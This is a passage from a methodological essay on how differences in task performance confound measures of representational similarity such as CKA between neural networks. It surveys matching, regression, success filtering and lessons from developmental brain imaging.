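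Later studies have also found shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two kinds of AI judge, including vendors' higher-tier models, but could not separate the possible causes.

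Some shared "errors" may be faults in the benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that developers often copy questions with wrong labels into new benchmarks. Strong models that all answer such a question correctly would appear to share a mistake. As models made fewer real mistakes, these cases would make up more of their measured errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of suspect labels on numerical estimation questions. Removing the 5.5% of items with such labels changed the models' average error per item by 5.3%, so faulty labels were not the main source of shared error there. However, the 15 models were small, and faulty labels may matter more for strong ones.

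Models can also score as similar because they share habits unrelated to knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports that, beyond overall skill, the largest pattern shared across 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one small model. CAPA assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so two models that both favour the letter A would score as similar. This bias probably matters most for weak models, which guess more, so it is unlikely to explain why strong models agree.

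### What carries over to representations

Before interpreting a CKA of 0.2 between A and B, the team should estimate the score expected from two unrelated models with the same competences, as it would for behavioural agreement. A difference in competence can also limit the maximum CKA, just as it limits the maximum behavioural agreement. In the earlier toy case, a failing model without the task pattern could not exceed a CKA of 0.58 with a competent one, even if they matched in everything else.

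The formula for behavioural agreement does not work for activations. If we record only whether each answer is right, accuracy fully describes an independent model. For example, one with 95% accuracy is right on a random 95% of items. Accuracy constrains activations much less. Suppose two competent models share a task pattern, and each also has two private patterns of strength 1. Their CKA is 0.33 if the task pattern has strength 1, 0.67 if it has strength 2, and 0.89 if it has strength 4. All three pairs could be equally accurate, so we cannot calculate an expected CKA from accuracy alone.

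Researchers would also have to agree on what "independent" means. Error consistency treats agreement as chance when it comes from both models being right. An equivalent correction for representations might subtract the similarity that comes from both models separating the classes, but many researchers would count that similarity as real.

Permutation calibration estimates an expected score by shuffling which items correspond, but it does not estimate the score that competence alone would produce. The measures can also still disagree after calibration. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) calibrated scores for 91 pairs of models and correlated them with the capability of the weaker model in each pair. The rank correlation was 0.68 for RSA, 0.40 for nearest-neighbour overlap and −0.38 for CKA. Because there is no agreed model of independent representations, researchers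 who want to account for competence have to regress similarity scores on performance or compare models that perform equally well.

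## Does matching the models' performance solve the problem?

If models A and B performed equally well, a performance gap could not explain a low similarity score between them. But A reaches 95% accuracy and B reaches 40%, and any change that equalizes their accuracy introduces another difference between them. Equally accurate models may also have learned different parts of the task. Regression can adjust for performance without changing the models, but only if the two architectures' accuracy ranges overlap.

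### Four ways to match

| Method | What stays the same | What becomes unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Stop A's training early | Architecture, size and task | Training time, and whether the run has finished |
| Train B for longer, on more data or at a larger size | The task, and model A | Training time, data or size |
| Choose equally accurate models from a pool | The models and the task | How typical each model is of its architecture |
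| Make the task easier until both succeed | Architecture and size | The new task and the one the team cared about |

Stopping A early takes no extra training, because A passes through 40% on its way to 95%. But the comparison then describes A before it has learned most of the task. In an earlier toy case, two architectures with unrelated solutions looked identical at that stage. Also, if the training recipe lowers the learning rate towards the end, as many do, B has been through that phase and A's checkpoint has not. The team could avoid this difference by giving A a short but complete run.

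Comparing the early version of A with the finished one is also useful, because they share an architecture and have the same 55-point performance gap as A and B. If their similarity score is 0.25, a score of 0.2 between A and B is weak evidence of an architectural difference. If it is 0.7, A's learning accounts for much less of the dissimilarity between A and B.

Improving B is the better option when B is merely undertrained. But if B needs more data or more neurons, its representation may change for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. For instance, a wider layer raises the similarity score expected by chance. New data can matter even more. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) uses CKNNA to compare many models that predict the energies and forces of atoms. One version of a network called MACE was trained on small organic molecules,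 and its representations differed from those of nearly all the models trained on materials, including another MACE with a very similar architecture.

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) also reports a large difference between models trained on different data. Steier removed information about which elements a molecule contains from several models' activations, then tested how well a linear probe could predict an electronic property from the rest. The probe's *R*², the share of the property's variance that it predicts, was 0.36 for a MACE model trained on millions of varied structures and 0.10 for one trained on a standard set of small molecules. But the first model also had about five times as many parameters and had learned to predict forces as well as energies. A team that replaces a weak model with a stronger release of the same architecture will often change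 several such things at once.

Choosing equally accurate models from a pool requires no retraining, but luck can make two models look equal when they aren't. Suppose runs of architecture A average 80% accuracy and runs of architecture B average 60%, and true accuracy varies between runs of each architecture with a standard deviation of 5 points. A test with 100 items adds about 5 points of sampling error. If one run of each architecture is chosen because it scored 70%, the A run was probably unlucky on the test and the B run lucky. The best estimates of their true accuracies are about 75% and 65%, a difference of ten points. Testing the chosen pair on fresh items would reveal this difference, but even a pair with equal true accuracy would consist of an unusually poor A run and an unusually good B run.

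An easier task can let both models perform well, but it may no longer test the ability in which they differed. It also changes the structure that CKA measures. If the task has two classes instead of ten, a single pattern can distinguish the classes, and two models that share that pattern may score close to 1 even if they handle the original ten classes very differently.

### Why equal accuracy is not equal competence

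Matching two models' overall accuracy can leave the asymmetric-competence problem in place for individual classes. Two classifiers with 70% accuracy on ten equally common classes might each classify seven classes correctly and fail on the other three. At least four of the seven must be the same for both models, but each model could also get three classes right that the other gets wrong. The models would then differ in performance on six of the ten classes despite having the same overall accuracy.

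A first step is to check which problems each model solves. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 language models on 800 problems and groups the problems by how many models solved them before computing CKA. This separates easy problems from hard ones, but it doesn't match the performance of any particular pair of models. If seven of the 14 models solve a problem, a given pair may include two models that solved it, one or none.

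Models can also give the same number of right answers with very different confidence. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. The first always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99, and the second gives 0.8. The first model's average cross-entropy loss is 0.93 and the second's is 0.50, because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. The models have the same accuracy but different losses, and matching them on loss would usually make their accuracies differ.

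Accuracy is even less informative when both models score near the maximum. Two models that both score 99% on an easy test could score 95% and 40% on a harder one. The team should match models at an accuracy low enough for differences in ability to show up in the scores, and check that the scores still match on harder items.

The performance measurement can also be wrong. Muller and Roberts (2026), in *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR*, ran one speech-recognition model with two pieces of software on the same 369 recordings. Its character error rate, the number of corrections needed per 100 characters, was 32% with the model's own software and 125% with a generic alternative. The rate can exceed 100% because a model can insert extra text. Neither program showed an error message, so a team that relied on the generic software might have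 matched this model with a far weaker one.

### Equal results from different representations

Models that match closely on one measure of performance can still have very different representations. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) trained simple probes to read physical measurements from the activations of eight vision models. Across the 28 pairs of models, CKA had no detectable correlation (0.03) with the difference in the probes' accuracy. The probes' *R*² differed by only 0.008 between SigLIP 2 and CLIP, but the two models had a CKA of 0.41. It differed by more, 0.033, between DINOv2 and DINOv3, but their CKA was 0.88.

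The result shows that matched models can be dissimilar. The researchers suggest this is because the probes had to predict only five numbers from 1,024-dimensional activations, so many different representations could support equally good predictions. But the accuracy differences in these two examples were much smaller than a 55-point gap, so the result doesn't show that a large gap would leave CKA unaffected.

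Steier found a similar case among models of crystals. Three of the models, including MACE and CHGNet, pass messages between neighbouring atoms, while a fourth, ORB v2, is based on a transformer. In the final layers, MACE and CHGNet had a CKA above 0.8, but ORB v2 scored below 0.4 with all three message-passing models. Even so, probes on ORB v2 and MACE could reach comparable *R*² for some properties. These scores measure only what a linear probe can extract, so the models might still differ in accuracy on the task they were built for. Steier considers the low CKA consistent with the difference in architecture, but the comparison did not hold training fixed.

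Other evidence on this family of models conflicts. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that researchers in 2025 found strong alignment between MACE and some models in a later version, Orb-v3, whereas Li and Walsh found almost no overlap in nearest neighbours in 2026. It also cites evidence that models of atoms become more like the best-performing one as their energy errors fall. Competence may therefore matter here too, but researchers have yet to test whether that trend holds after calibration for chance.

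It can be hard to tell which of two models performs better. Steier trained two architectures, PaiNN and MACE, for 30 epochs each to predict the gap between two electron energy levels in a molecule. A linear probe on PaiNN's activations predicted this gap with an *R*² of 0.95, compared with 0.72 for MACE. Steier suggests that MACE learns this property less efficiently and that the difference in prediction quality may affect the comparison of representations. But Steier lists the models' own test errors as 82 millielectronvolts for PaiNN and 26 for MACE. If both errors are on the same scale, MACE's own predictions were more accurate than PaiNN's even though its probe result was worse, so a team would have to choose one of these measures before matching the models.

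### A comparison that needs a third model

Muller and Roberts did not match their models, and they explain what this prevents them from concluding. They studied speech recognition for people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech hard to articulate. They added small trainable components called adapters to the lower, middle or upper third of each model's encoder, or to all of it. On a Mandarin dataset, adapting the upper third worked best for Qwen3-ASR but worst for Whisper-small, which did best when the whole encoder was adapted.

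The contrast may come from the models' initial competence rather than their architecture. Before adaptation, Whisper-small had a character error rate of 78% and Qwen3-ASR had one of 32%. A weak model may need corrections throughout its encoder, while a stronger one needs only an adjustment near the top. Muller and Roberts consider this the most likely explanation and say that their comparison confounds competence with architecture. The two models also differ in depth, size, training data and how many times per second they represent sound.

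A third model with matched competence is needed, such as a Whisper model with an error rate near 32%. If adapting the upper third worked best for it too, competence would be the likelier explanation. If adapting the whole encoder still worked best, the cause would more likely be something the two Whisper models share. However, the stronger Whisper would probably have to be larger, so the test would replace a gap in competence with a gap in size.

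A second dataset, of English words, complicates the competence explanation. The performance gap looked even wider there, though the comparison is rough because the figures are a word error rate for Whisper-small (119%) and a character error rate for Qwen3-ASR (42%). If a wider gap always produced a larger difference in the best placement, the two models should have disagreed more on the English words, but neither did best with the upper third.

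### Adjusting for performance with regression

Instead of matching models, the team can train many runs of each architecture, compute CKA for every pair and estimate how much of the variation goes with accuracy. For runs *i* and *j* with accuracies *p*, a simple regression is

$$s_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\mathrm{cross}_{ij}+\beta_2\,|p_i-p_j|+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *s* is the similarity score, and *cross* is 1 if the runs have different architectures and 0 otherwise. The performance gap is a *covariate*, a variable included in the regression to hold it constant. *β*₁ is the estimated effect of comparing across architectures when there is no gap.

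This works if some A runs and some B runs have similar accuracies. If every A run reaches exactly 95% and every B run exactly 40%, the accuracy gap is 55 points for every mixed pair and zero for every other pair. The regression then cannot separate *β*₁ from *β*₂, because the gap depends entirely on whether the pair is mixed.

If accuracy varies only a little within each architecture, the regression can be calculated but its results are unreliable. In the first toy case, architecture had no effect of its own, but pairs of A runs scored 0.83, pairs of B runs 0.50 and mixed pairs 0.29. Suppose accuracy also varies by the same few points within each architecture without changing the representations. These small gaps make no difference to CKA, so the estimate of *β*₂ is zero. The estimated effect of architecture is then the whole difference between mixed pairs and the average same-architecture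 pair, 0.29 − 0.67 = −0.38, when it should be zero.

The regression extrapolates by treating the effect of a 55-point gap as a scaled-up version of the effect of a 3-point gap, although the data contain no same-architecture pair with a large gap and no mixed pair with a small one. The usual standard error doesn't account for this problem because its calculation assumes the relationship is linear. The team would need runs with scores spread between 40% and 95%. If B never scores above 40%, no regression can show what a competent B would look like.

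The choice of covariate also matters, because a performance gap of zero can mean that both models are competent or that both are failing. Instead of the gap, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* uses the weaker model's ability to predict text. In the toy case, this would separate the competent pairs from the rest but would not distinguish failing pairs from mixed ones. Including the accuracy of both the weaker and the stronger model distinguishes all three kinds of pair. Even then, the adjustment answers only the question about equal competence.

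### Similarity and cooperation between language models

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) used a performance gap as a control. They paired 23 language models in every combination, including each model with itself, which gave 276 pairs. The pairs played four cooperative games and did four creative tasks. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner had to guess the secret word. The most similar pair, as measured by CKA on ordinary text, made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar pair. On the creative tasks, more similar pairs produced less varied answers.

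Similar pairs might cooperate well only because their members are equally capable. The researchers therefore added the difference between the two models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to a regression of the form

$$Y_{ij}=\alpha+\beta\,\mathrm{CKA}_{ij}+\gamma\,|m_i-m_j|+u_i+v_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where *Y* is the outcome of a game and *m* is an MMLU score. The terms *u* and *v* allow each model its own general tendency to do well or badly, whoever its partner is. They also help with the problem that pairs sharing a model are not independent.

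Pairs of more similar models still cooperated better and produced less novel work, so the performance gap, at least as far as MMLU captures it, does not explain these main trends. But MMLU tests knowledge, and two models with equal scores could differ in how well they give hints or negotiate.

A separate regression controlled for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, shared a tokenizer or differed in size. Similarity was again the strongest predictor. Potter and colleagues do not describe a regression that includes both these factors and the MMLU gap.

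Potter and colleagues also address a different question. Their regression shows that CKA similarity predicts cooperation among pairs of models with equal MMLU gaps, whereas the team wants to know whether architecture predicts similarity among models with equal accuracy. Potter and colleagues' models, which range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, would suit the team's analysis better than A and B if the families overlap in performance.

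### Removing input similarity is a different correction

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) corrects similarity measures for the similarity between inputs, not for differences in task performance. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, even an untrained one. Two networks can therefore have a high CKA because they received the same images.

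Their method starts with a table *K*₀ of similarities between the raw inputs. It subtracts as much of this table as possible from each model's Gram matrix *K*:

$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K_0$$

The regression sets *α̂* to minimize the remainder. After removing negative eigenvalues, the researchers compute CKA from the two remainders.

In one example, they compared the first layers of two image networks after adding random noise to every weight. CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and its version fine-tuned on new images. The correction lowered the scores to 0.43 for the noisy pair and 0.72 for the trained and fine-tuned pair. It was less useful in deep layers, where neither the old nor the new measures could distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones.

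The formula doesn't include accuracy, and removing the input pattern can make a performance gap affect the scores more. If we remove it from every model in the toy case, two competent models score 0.80, while a competent model and a failing one score 0. The difference between the two kinds of pair grows from 0.54 to 0.80. Cui and colleagues would probably welcome this, because they want scores to reflect what networks can do. They found that the corrected CKA correlates more strongly with similarity in accuracy on unfamiliar data, and they consider this an improvement. It is a drawback for a team that wants to keep competence out of its comparison.

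### The same problem in brain imaging

Neuroscientists met this problem decades ago, when they began to scan children, older people and patients who performed worse than the adults they were compared with. *Scanning patients with tasks they can perform* (Price and Friston, 1999) sets out the rule that low activity in a patient's brain region is interpretable only if the patient responds normally, which shows that the region was not necessary for the task. If the patient fails, the low activity could be a cause of the failure or a consequence of it. By the same reasoning, if B lacks one of A's patterns but still solves the task, the pattern is not necessary, but if B fails, the pattern's absence is much harder to interpret. Researchers cannot use this rule to study tasks that patients have lost the ability to do.

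*The "Task B problem" and other considerations in developmental functional neuroimaging* (Church, Petersen and Schlaggar, 2010) reviews ways to handle groups that differ in performance. Researchers can adjust the task's difficulty, select subgroups that performed equally well, or include performance as a covariate. These methods correspond closely to the options for comparing neural networks.

In 2002, Schlaggar and colleagues compared subgroups of children and adults matched for performance. Science News' *Verbal Brains* describes how they scanned 21 adults and 19 children aged 7 to 10 during three tasks in which participants answered one word with another. A difference in brain activity that disappears when the children and adults compared perform equally well probably reflects performance, while one that remains may reflect age. The researchers concluded that some of the adults' responses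 came from physical brain maturation that the children had yet to undergo.

A later study, *Developmental changes in human cerebral functional organization for word generation* (Brown, Lugar and colleagues, 2005), also identified brain regions whose activity differed between children and young adults despite equivalent performance. In WashU's *Adult and child brains perform tasks differently* (2005), Schlaggar explains that the children used a different set of regions to reach comparable performance. A real difference can therefore remain after matching, as it did for the vision models with nearly equal probes.

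One objection is that matched subgroups do not represent their groups. *Contrasting neurofunctional correlates of face- and visuospatial-processing in children and adolescents* compared typically developing children with children who had Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that impairs spatial skills. On a task based on Tetris, the two groups averaged 87% and 62% accuracy respectively, so any matched subgroups must lean towards the best performers with the syndrome and the worst without it. The researchers repeated their analysis with matched children, and the pattern of group differences across the brain correlated with the original pattern at 0.77 to 0.90, depending on the task. This suggests that performance did not produce the main differences. But the matched children also belonged to the full sample, which would raise the correlations, and the result is weak evidence about children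 who could not be matched.

Adjusting difficulty to match performance can itself create differences. In a stop-signal task, participants must halt a movement when a signal appears, and the computer makes stopping harder for people who are good at it. *Individual differences in stop-related activity are inflated by the adaptive algorithm* compares good and poor stoppers among 210 people. When the researchers resampled the trials to equalise difficulty, the groups' brain activity differed less, so part of the original difference had come from the procedure that kept their success rates close.

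*Motor co-activation in siblings of patients with juvenile myoclonic epilepsy* compares siblings' brain activity when remembering one step back in a memory task with healthy controls' activity when remembering two. The median success rates were 77% and 88%, and the paper treats them as comparable because the difference was not statistically significant. But in a small sample, a non-significant difference is weak evidence of equality, and the groups were no longer doing the same task.

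Poldrack (2000) raised a related problem for studies of learning, in which a person's performance changes between scans. A network's early and late checkpoints likewise differ in both training time and performance.

In at least one direct test, adding performance as a covariate did not correct for performance differences. *Artifactual fMRI group and condition differences driven by performance confounds* (Murphy and Garavan, 2004) reanalysed data from two tasks in which people had to hold back a response. One dataset compared young and elderly people, and the other compared easier and harder conditions within one group. Murphy and Garavan analysed each dataset twice, once with errors separated from correct responses and once with errors counted as correct. Counting errors as correct produced many false differences and hid many real ones, and adding performance as a covariate did not fix this.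 In simulations, surprisingly few errors were enough to change the maps of brain activity significantly.

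## What happens when only successful runs or correctly solved items are compared?

When Murphy and Garavan reanalysed brain scans, separating errors from correct responses avoided false differences that remained after adjusting for performance. Researchers comparing neural networks can try the same approach by discarding failed items, an agent's failed attempts at a task, or whole failed training runs before computing CKA. Each kind of *success filtering* suits a different question and favours different material.

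| What the team keeps | Question it can answer | What the filter favours |
|---|---|---|
| Items that both models get right | Do the models represent their shared successes alike? | Items that the weaker model finds easy, and lucky guesses |
| Episodes in which an agent succeeds | How does each agent represent the situations it meets on the way to success? | Easier tasks, lucky attempts, and the states along each agent's own route |
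| Training runs that reach a set score | Do the architectures find similar solutions when training works? | Lucky seeds, if success is rare |

### Items that both models solve

Suppose the team tests A and B on 1,000 items. A gets 950 right and B gets 400. If the team keeps only the items both models get right, between 350 and 400 remain, because A misses only 50 items. If the models' errors are independent, 380 remain. The filter therefore discards about 60% of A's successes but at most an eighth of B's, so the remaining items are roughly those that B gets right.

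B may have answered some of those items correctly by chance. If the items are multiple-choice questions with four options, and B can solve 200 of them and picks at random on the other 800, it will get about 200 of those 800 right. It would then score about 400, with about half of its correct answers due to luck.

Filtering can even create similarity near the output. Suppose the task has two classes, and each model's last layer is a single neuron that outputs 1 for one class and −1 for the other. A is right 95% of the time and B guesses at random. Over all 1,000 items, their CKA is close to 0. On the items that both get right, both neurons always indicate the correct class, so their CKA is 1, even though B was right only by chance. To avoid this, the team can choose the items using one run of each architecture and compute CKA on other runs. A new run of B would guess differently, so the score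 would return to about 0.

The remaining items may also come from fewer classes. If B has learned only four of ten classes well, most of the items it gets right will come from those four. A narrower range of classes can lower CKA by itself, as it probably did for the dog images in the Re-Align Challenge.

Finally, a smaller set of items has a higher chance floor. For two unrelated layers of 768 neurons whose variance is spread evenly, the floor is about 0.43 with 1,000 items and 0.67 with 380. An uncorrected CKA could therefore rise after filtering even if the models were no more alike on the remaining items. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes a formula that extends this calculation to layers of different widths, where the floor is roughly the geometric mean of the two layers' separate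 floors. For layers of 768 and 4,096 neurons, the same drop from 1,000 to 380 items raises the floor from 0.59 to 0.78.

### Correcting for the smaller set

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) traces the bias in CKA to the diagonals of the two Gram matrices. The diagonal entries compare each input with itself, so they are positive even when the models are unrelated. Their contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs, so it matters most in small sets. The standard correction, debiased CKA, leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the centering to match.

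Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity between random matrices, even when one had 250,000 columns. They also compared image networks with human brain recordings. For one type of recording, uncorrected CKA was as high when they shuffled the rows as when each recording was matched with the right image. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings.

The correction doesn't remove all the bias, because CKA is a ratio and the correction treats its numerator and denominator separately. Researchers can check what bias remains by shuffling the pairs. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), debiased CKA for shuffled pairs was at most 0.00054, but that test used 25,000 samples, and a score from 380 items would be much noisier. Gröger and colleagues' permutation calibration also works here, provided the team shuffles within the filtered set, because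 a threshold based on all 1,000 items would be too low for 380.

A simpler check is to compare the shared successes with random subsets of the same size. The team draws 380 of the 1,000 items at random, computes CKA, and repeats this many times. If the random subsets average 0.70 and the shared successes have a CKA of 0.71, filtering has had little effect beyond reducing the number of items. If the shared successes have a CKA of 0.85, the models are more alike on those items than on a typical set, although the selection effect near the output could still explain the difference.

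With more than two models, each pair has its own set of shared successes. Two strong models may share 900 items while a strong and a weak one share 380, so the two pairs' scores have different floors and describe different items. Using only the items that every model solved removes both problems, but that set shrinks quickly as models are added. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 19 coding agents on 500 tasks and found only 29 that every agent solved. Researchers can instead keep items that most models solved, but some pairs will then include failures.

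### Are models more alike on the problems they fail?

Models may not be most alike on the problems they solve in common. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang gave 14 language models 800 problems, 200 from each of four benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The models' accuracy ranged from 24.5% to 70.9%. For each problem, the researchers recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. They averaged linear CKA over all 91 pairs of models.

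CKA was 0.897 on the hard problems, which at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the easy ones, which at least ten solved. Adding two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters left the difference nearly the same, at 0.062. The difference was absent in the early layers and largest near the end of the network.

They also divided the problems for each pair according to which of the two models was right. The set sizes in the table are averages calculated from the study's counts of how many models solved each problem. A problem that *k* models solved is a shared success for *k*(*k* − 1)/2 of the 91 pairs.

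| Result for the pair | Average number of problems | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 242 | 0.897 |
| One right, one wrong | 327 | 0.935 |
| Both wrong | 230 | 0.959 |

CKA was lowest on problems that both models solved, so keeping only those problems would have made these models look less alike. If a difference in success made representations less alike on individual problems, CKA should have been lowest where only one model was right.

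Agreement on the answer did not explain the pattern either. CKA was 0.906 on problems where the two models gave the same answer and 0.951 where they gave different ones.

Mathematics was an exception. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has only a few correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly, whereas problems in the other benchmarks can be solved in several ways. They thought of this explanation after seeing the result and say it needs independent testing.

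They suggest that the main pattern arises from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to a transformer's current activations. If a model spreads its attention evenly, its activations are close to an average over the whole prompt, which may differ little between models. If it focuses on a few tokens, which ones it focuses on may be specific to that model. They measured the spread with entropy, which is higher when attention is more even. In six models, attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.48 in absolute value.

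This supports only the first half of the explanation. The researchers did not test whether changing the models' attention changes CKA, and they describe the analysis as correlational. Prompt length could also be a factor, because the maximum possible entropy rises with the number of tokens, and longer problems may be harder. The GSM8K results are also hard to explain this way. The researchers argue that in mathematics even focused attention is similar across models, which could explain the high score on easy problems. But diffuse attention should still make models alike on hard problems, where CKA fell to 0.76.

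The shared structure may also have little to do with how the models reach their answers. Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the size of the drop seems to depend on how they grouped the layers. A probe trained on one model predicted another model's success with 66% accuracy, slightly better than the 62.9% from always choosing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions that the probe used, only 1.5% of the model's answers changed, or 5.5% in a larger test.

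### Could sample size explain the result?

The hard set had 201 problems and the easy set had 224, while layers in language models of this size have thousands of neurons. With 2,000 neurons and evenly spread variance, the chance floor for 201 problems would be 0.91. The measured scores are slightly lower, so the activations must have fewer effective dimensions than neurons, but chance could still account for much of a score near 0.9. The researchers acknowledge this risk and note that they centered the activations, but centering hardly changes the floor.

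The difference between the scores is harder to attribute to chance. If both sets have the same number of effective dimensions, whatever that number is, the 23 extra easy problems can lower the floor by at most 0.03, which is less than half the measured difference of 0.067. Set size also doesn't explain the order in the table. The set both models got right and the set both got wrong have nearly the same average size, but their CKA scores differ by 0.062. The mixed set is the largest, so it should have the lowest floor, yet it scored higher than the set both models got right.

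Usama and Chang repeated the analysis on four models without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. CKA was 0.962 on the 173 problems that none of the four solved and 0.827 on the 100 that all of them solved. This is stronger evidence than the earlier test because the solved set here is smaller, which should have raised its CKA by chance.

Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for hard problems (0.645) than for easy ones (0.584). The number of neighbours is five in the main text but ten in the appendix. With either number, two unrelated models would overlap by no more than 0.05, so both scores are far above chance. SVCCA similarity was also higher for hard problems (0.847) than for easy ones (0.793).

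These checks leave two problems. The activations for hard and easy problems may differ in effective dimension, which would give the two sets different floors even if they were the same size. A debiased score or a shuffled control for each set would settle this. The hard and easy sets may also contain different proportions of each benchmark. The advantage of hard problems within each benchmark was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions, 0.007 for everyday situations and −0.122 for mathematics. The simple average of these values is only 0.02, so some of the overall difference may come from the mix of benchmarks.

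Sample size also affects the scores for single benchmarks more. Each benchmark has just 200 problems, and the researchers give the sizes of the hard and easy sets only for the four benchmarks combined. If a benchmark had 20 hard problems and 100 easy ones, and the activations had 100 effective dimensions, the floor would be 0.83 for the hard set and 0.50 for the easy set. A benchmark with fewer easy problems than hard ones would have the opposite bias. Unequal sets could therefore produce a difference in either direction, including the reversal on GSM8K.

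On the five problems that all 14 models solved, CKA was 0.912, higher than on the easy set as a whole. But five problems are far too few for the score to mean much.

### Episodes in which an agent succeeds

Filtering is more complicated for agents, which take a series of actions, because their inputs depend on their earlier actions. CKA needs both models' activations for the same inputs, but two agents that solve the same task may never receive the same inputs. Their attempts may also differ in length. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that one coding agent usually took two to three times as many steps as another.

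Successful episodes also contain different situations from failed ones. In *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), agents based on language models won 347 of 2,246 episodes of simple video games. The agents spent an average of 137 steps continuously bumping into walls in episodes they lost, compared with 14 in those they won. Keeping only the wins would remove most of the activations recorded while an agent was stuck.

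Success depends on the task as well as the agent. For each of the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, failed episodes were on average 14% to 112% longer than successful ones. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, the successful episodes were longer, at 44.0 steps against 39.6. Hard tasks take more steps and cause more failures, so averages over all tasks hide that successful agents often do more work on a given task. If a team compares all of a stronger agent's successful episodes with all of a weaker one's, the stronger agent's will include harder tasks, and any difference in representation may come from the tasks. The team should at least restrict the comparison to tasks that both agents solved.

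Chance affects which runs pass a success filter. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific programming, 28% of model-task pairs produced both a success and a failure within three attempts. Gemini's outcome varied between attempts on 33 of 85 tasks, but Astra's on only eight. Filtering on one attempt would therefore select a less repeatable set of tasks for Gemini than for Astra. Running each task several times would let researchers keep tasks that both models solve reliably.

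Researchers can obtain matching inputs by recording episodes from each agent and giving the same transcripts to both models. Each model then processes some situations that it would not have reached itself. In a small environment, researchers can instead use every possible state.

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks, identical except for their output layers, until both solved a maze consistently. One used DQN, an algorithm that learns how much reward to expect from each action. The other used PPO, which adjusts the choice of actions directly. They then recorded both networks' activations for every state in the maze, so the comparison did not depend on the route either agent preferred.

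The networks' representations differed even though both solved the task. DQN gave similar activations to states that are equivalent by symmetry, such as mirror-image positions equally far from the goal. PPO gave similar activations to states that require the same move. Halvagal and colleagues also trained a third algorithm, which learns expected rewards like DQN but collects training data like PPO. Its representation resembled DQN's, so the difference probably came from what the algorithms learn to predict. Each algorithm's pattern appeared before its performance peaked.

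### Training runs that reach a criterion

The maze experiment also filtered training runs, because the researchers kept training until both networks succeeded. This kind of filter suits tasks on which some runs succeed and others mostly fail. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many model sizes, the runs formed a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster.

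They then measured the share of runs that exceeded 20% accuracy separately from the average accuracy of those runs. Both mostly rose gradually as the models grew, even where the most common result jumped suddenly. Averaging over all runs would have combined how often a model learns the skill with how well it performs after learning it.

Comparing only successful runs shows how networks that learn the task represent it, but not how often training produces such networks. Suppose 95 of 100 runs of model A reach the criterion and only 10 of 100 runs of model B do. Those 10 may represent the task exactly as A's successful runs do, but most people who train B would get a network that doesn't. Researchers should therefore report how many runs of each model succeeded along with the similarity score.

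The criterion for success also has to be high enough to exclude guessing. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues reset parts of a small language model with 80 different seeds and trained it further on text that included some questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. When these questions made up 10% of the mix, one cluster of runs stayed near 0% accuracy because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The other cluster scored at least 25%, which is the accuracy expected from guessing. A criterion of 20% would have included runs that had learned only the format.

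Even runs that pass a strict criterion may have learned different solutions. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied 3,400 recurrent networks across four tasks and found large internal differences among networks with similar performance.

### Screening models before studying them

Researchers can also apply a performance criterion to trained models before examining their activations. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a language model represents the path it does not choose. Each test described a small network of paths and asked the model to choose between two first moves. Sion reasoned that if a model chose almost at random, failing to find the unchosen path in its activations would reveal little. Price and Friston had made much the same argument about patients who fail a task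 in the scanner.

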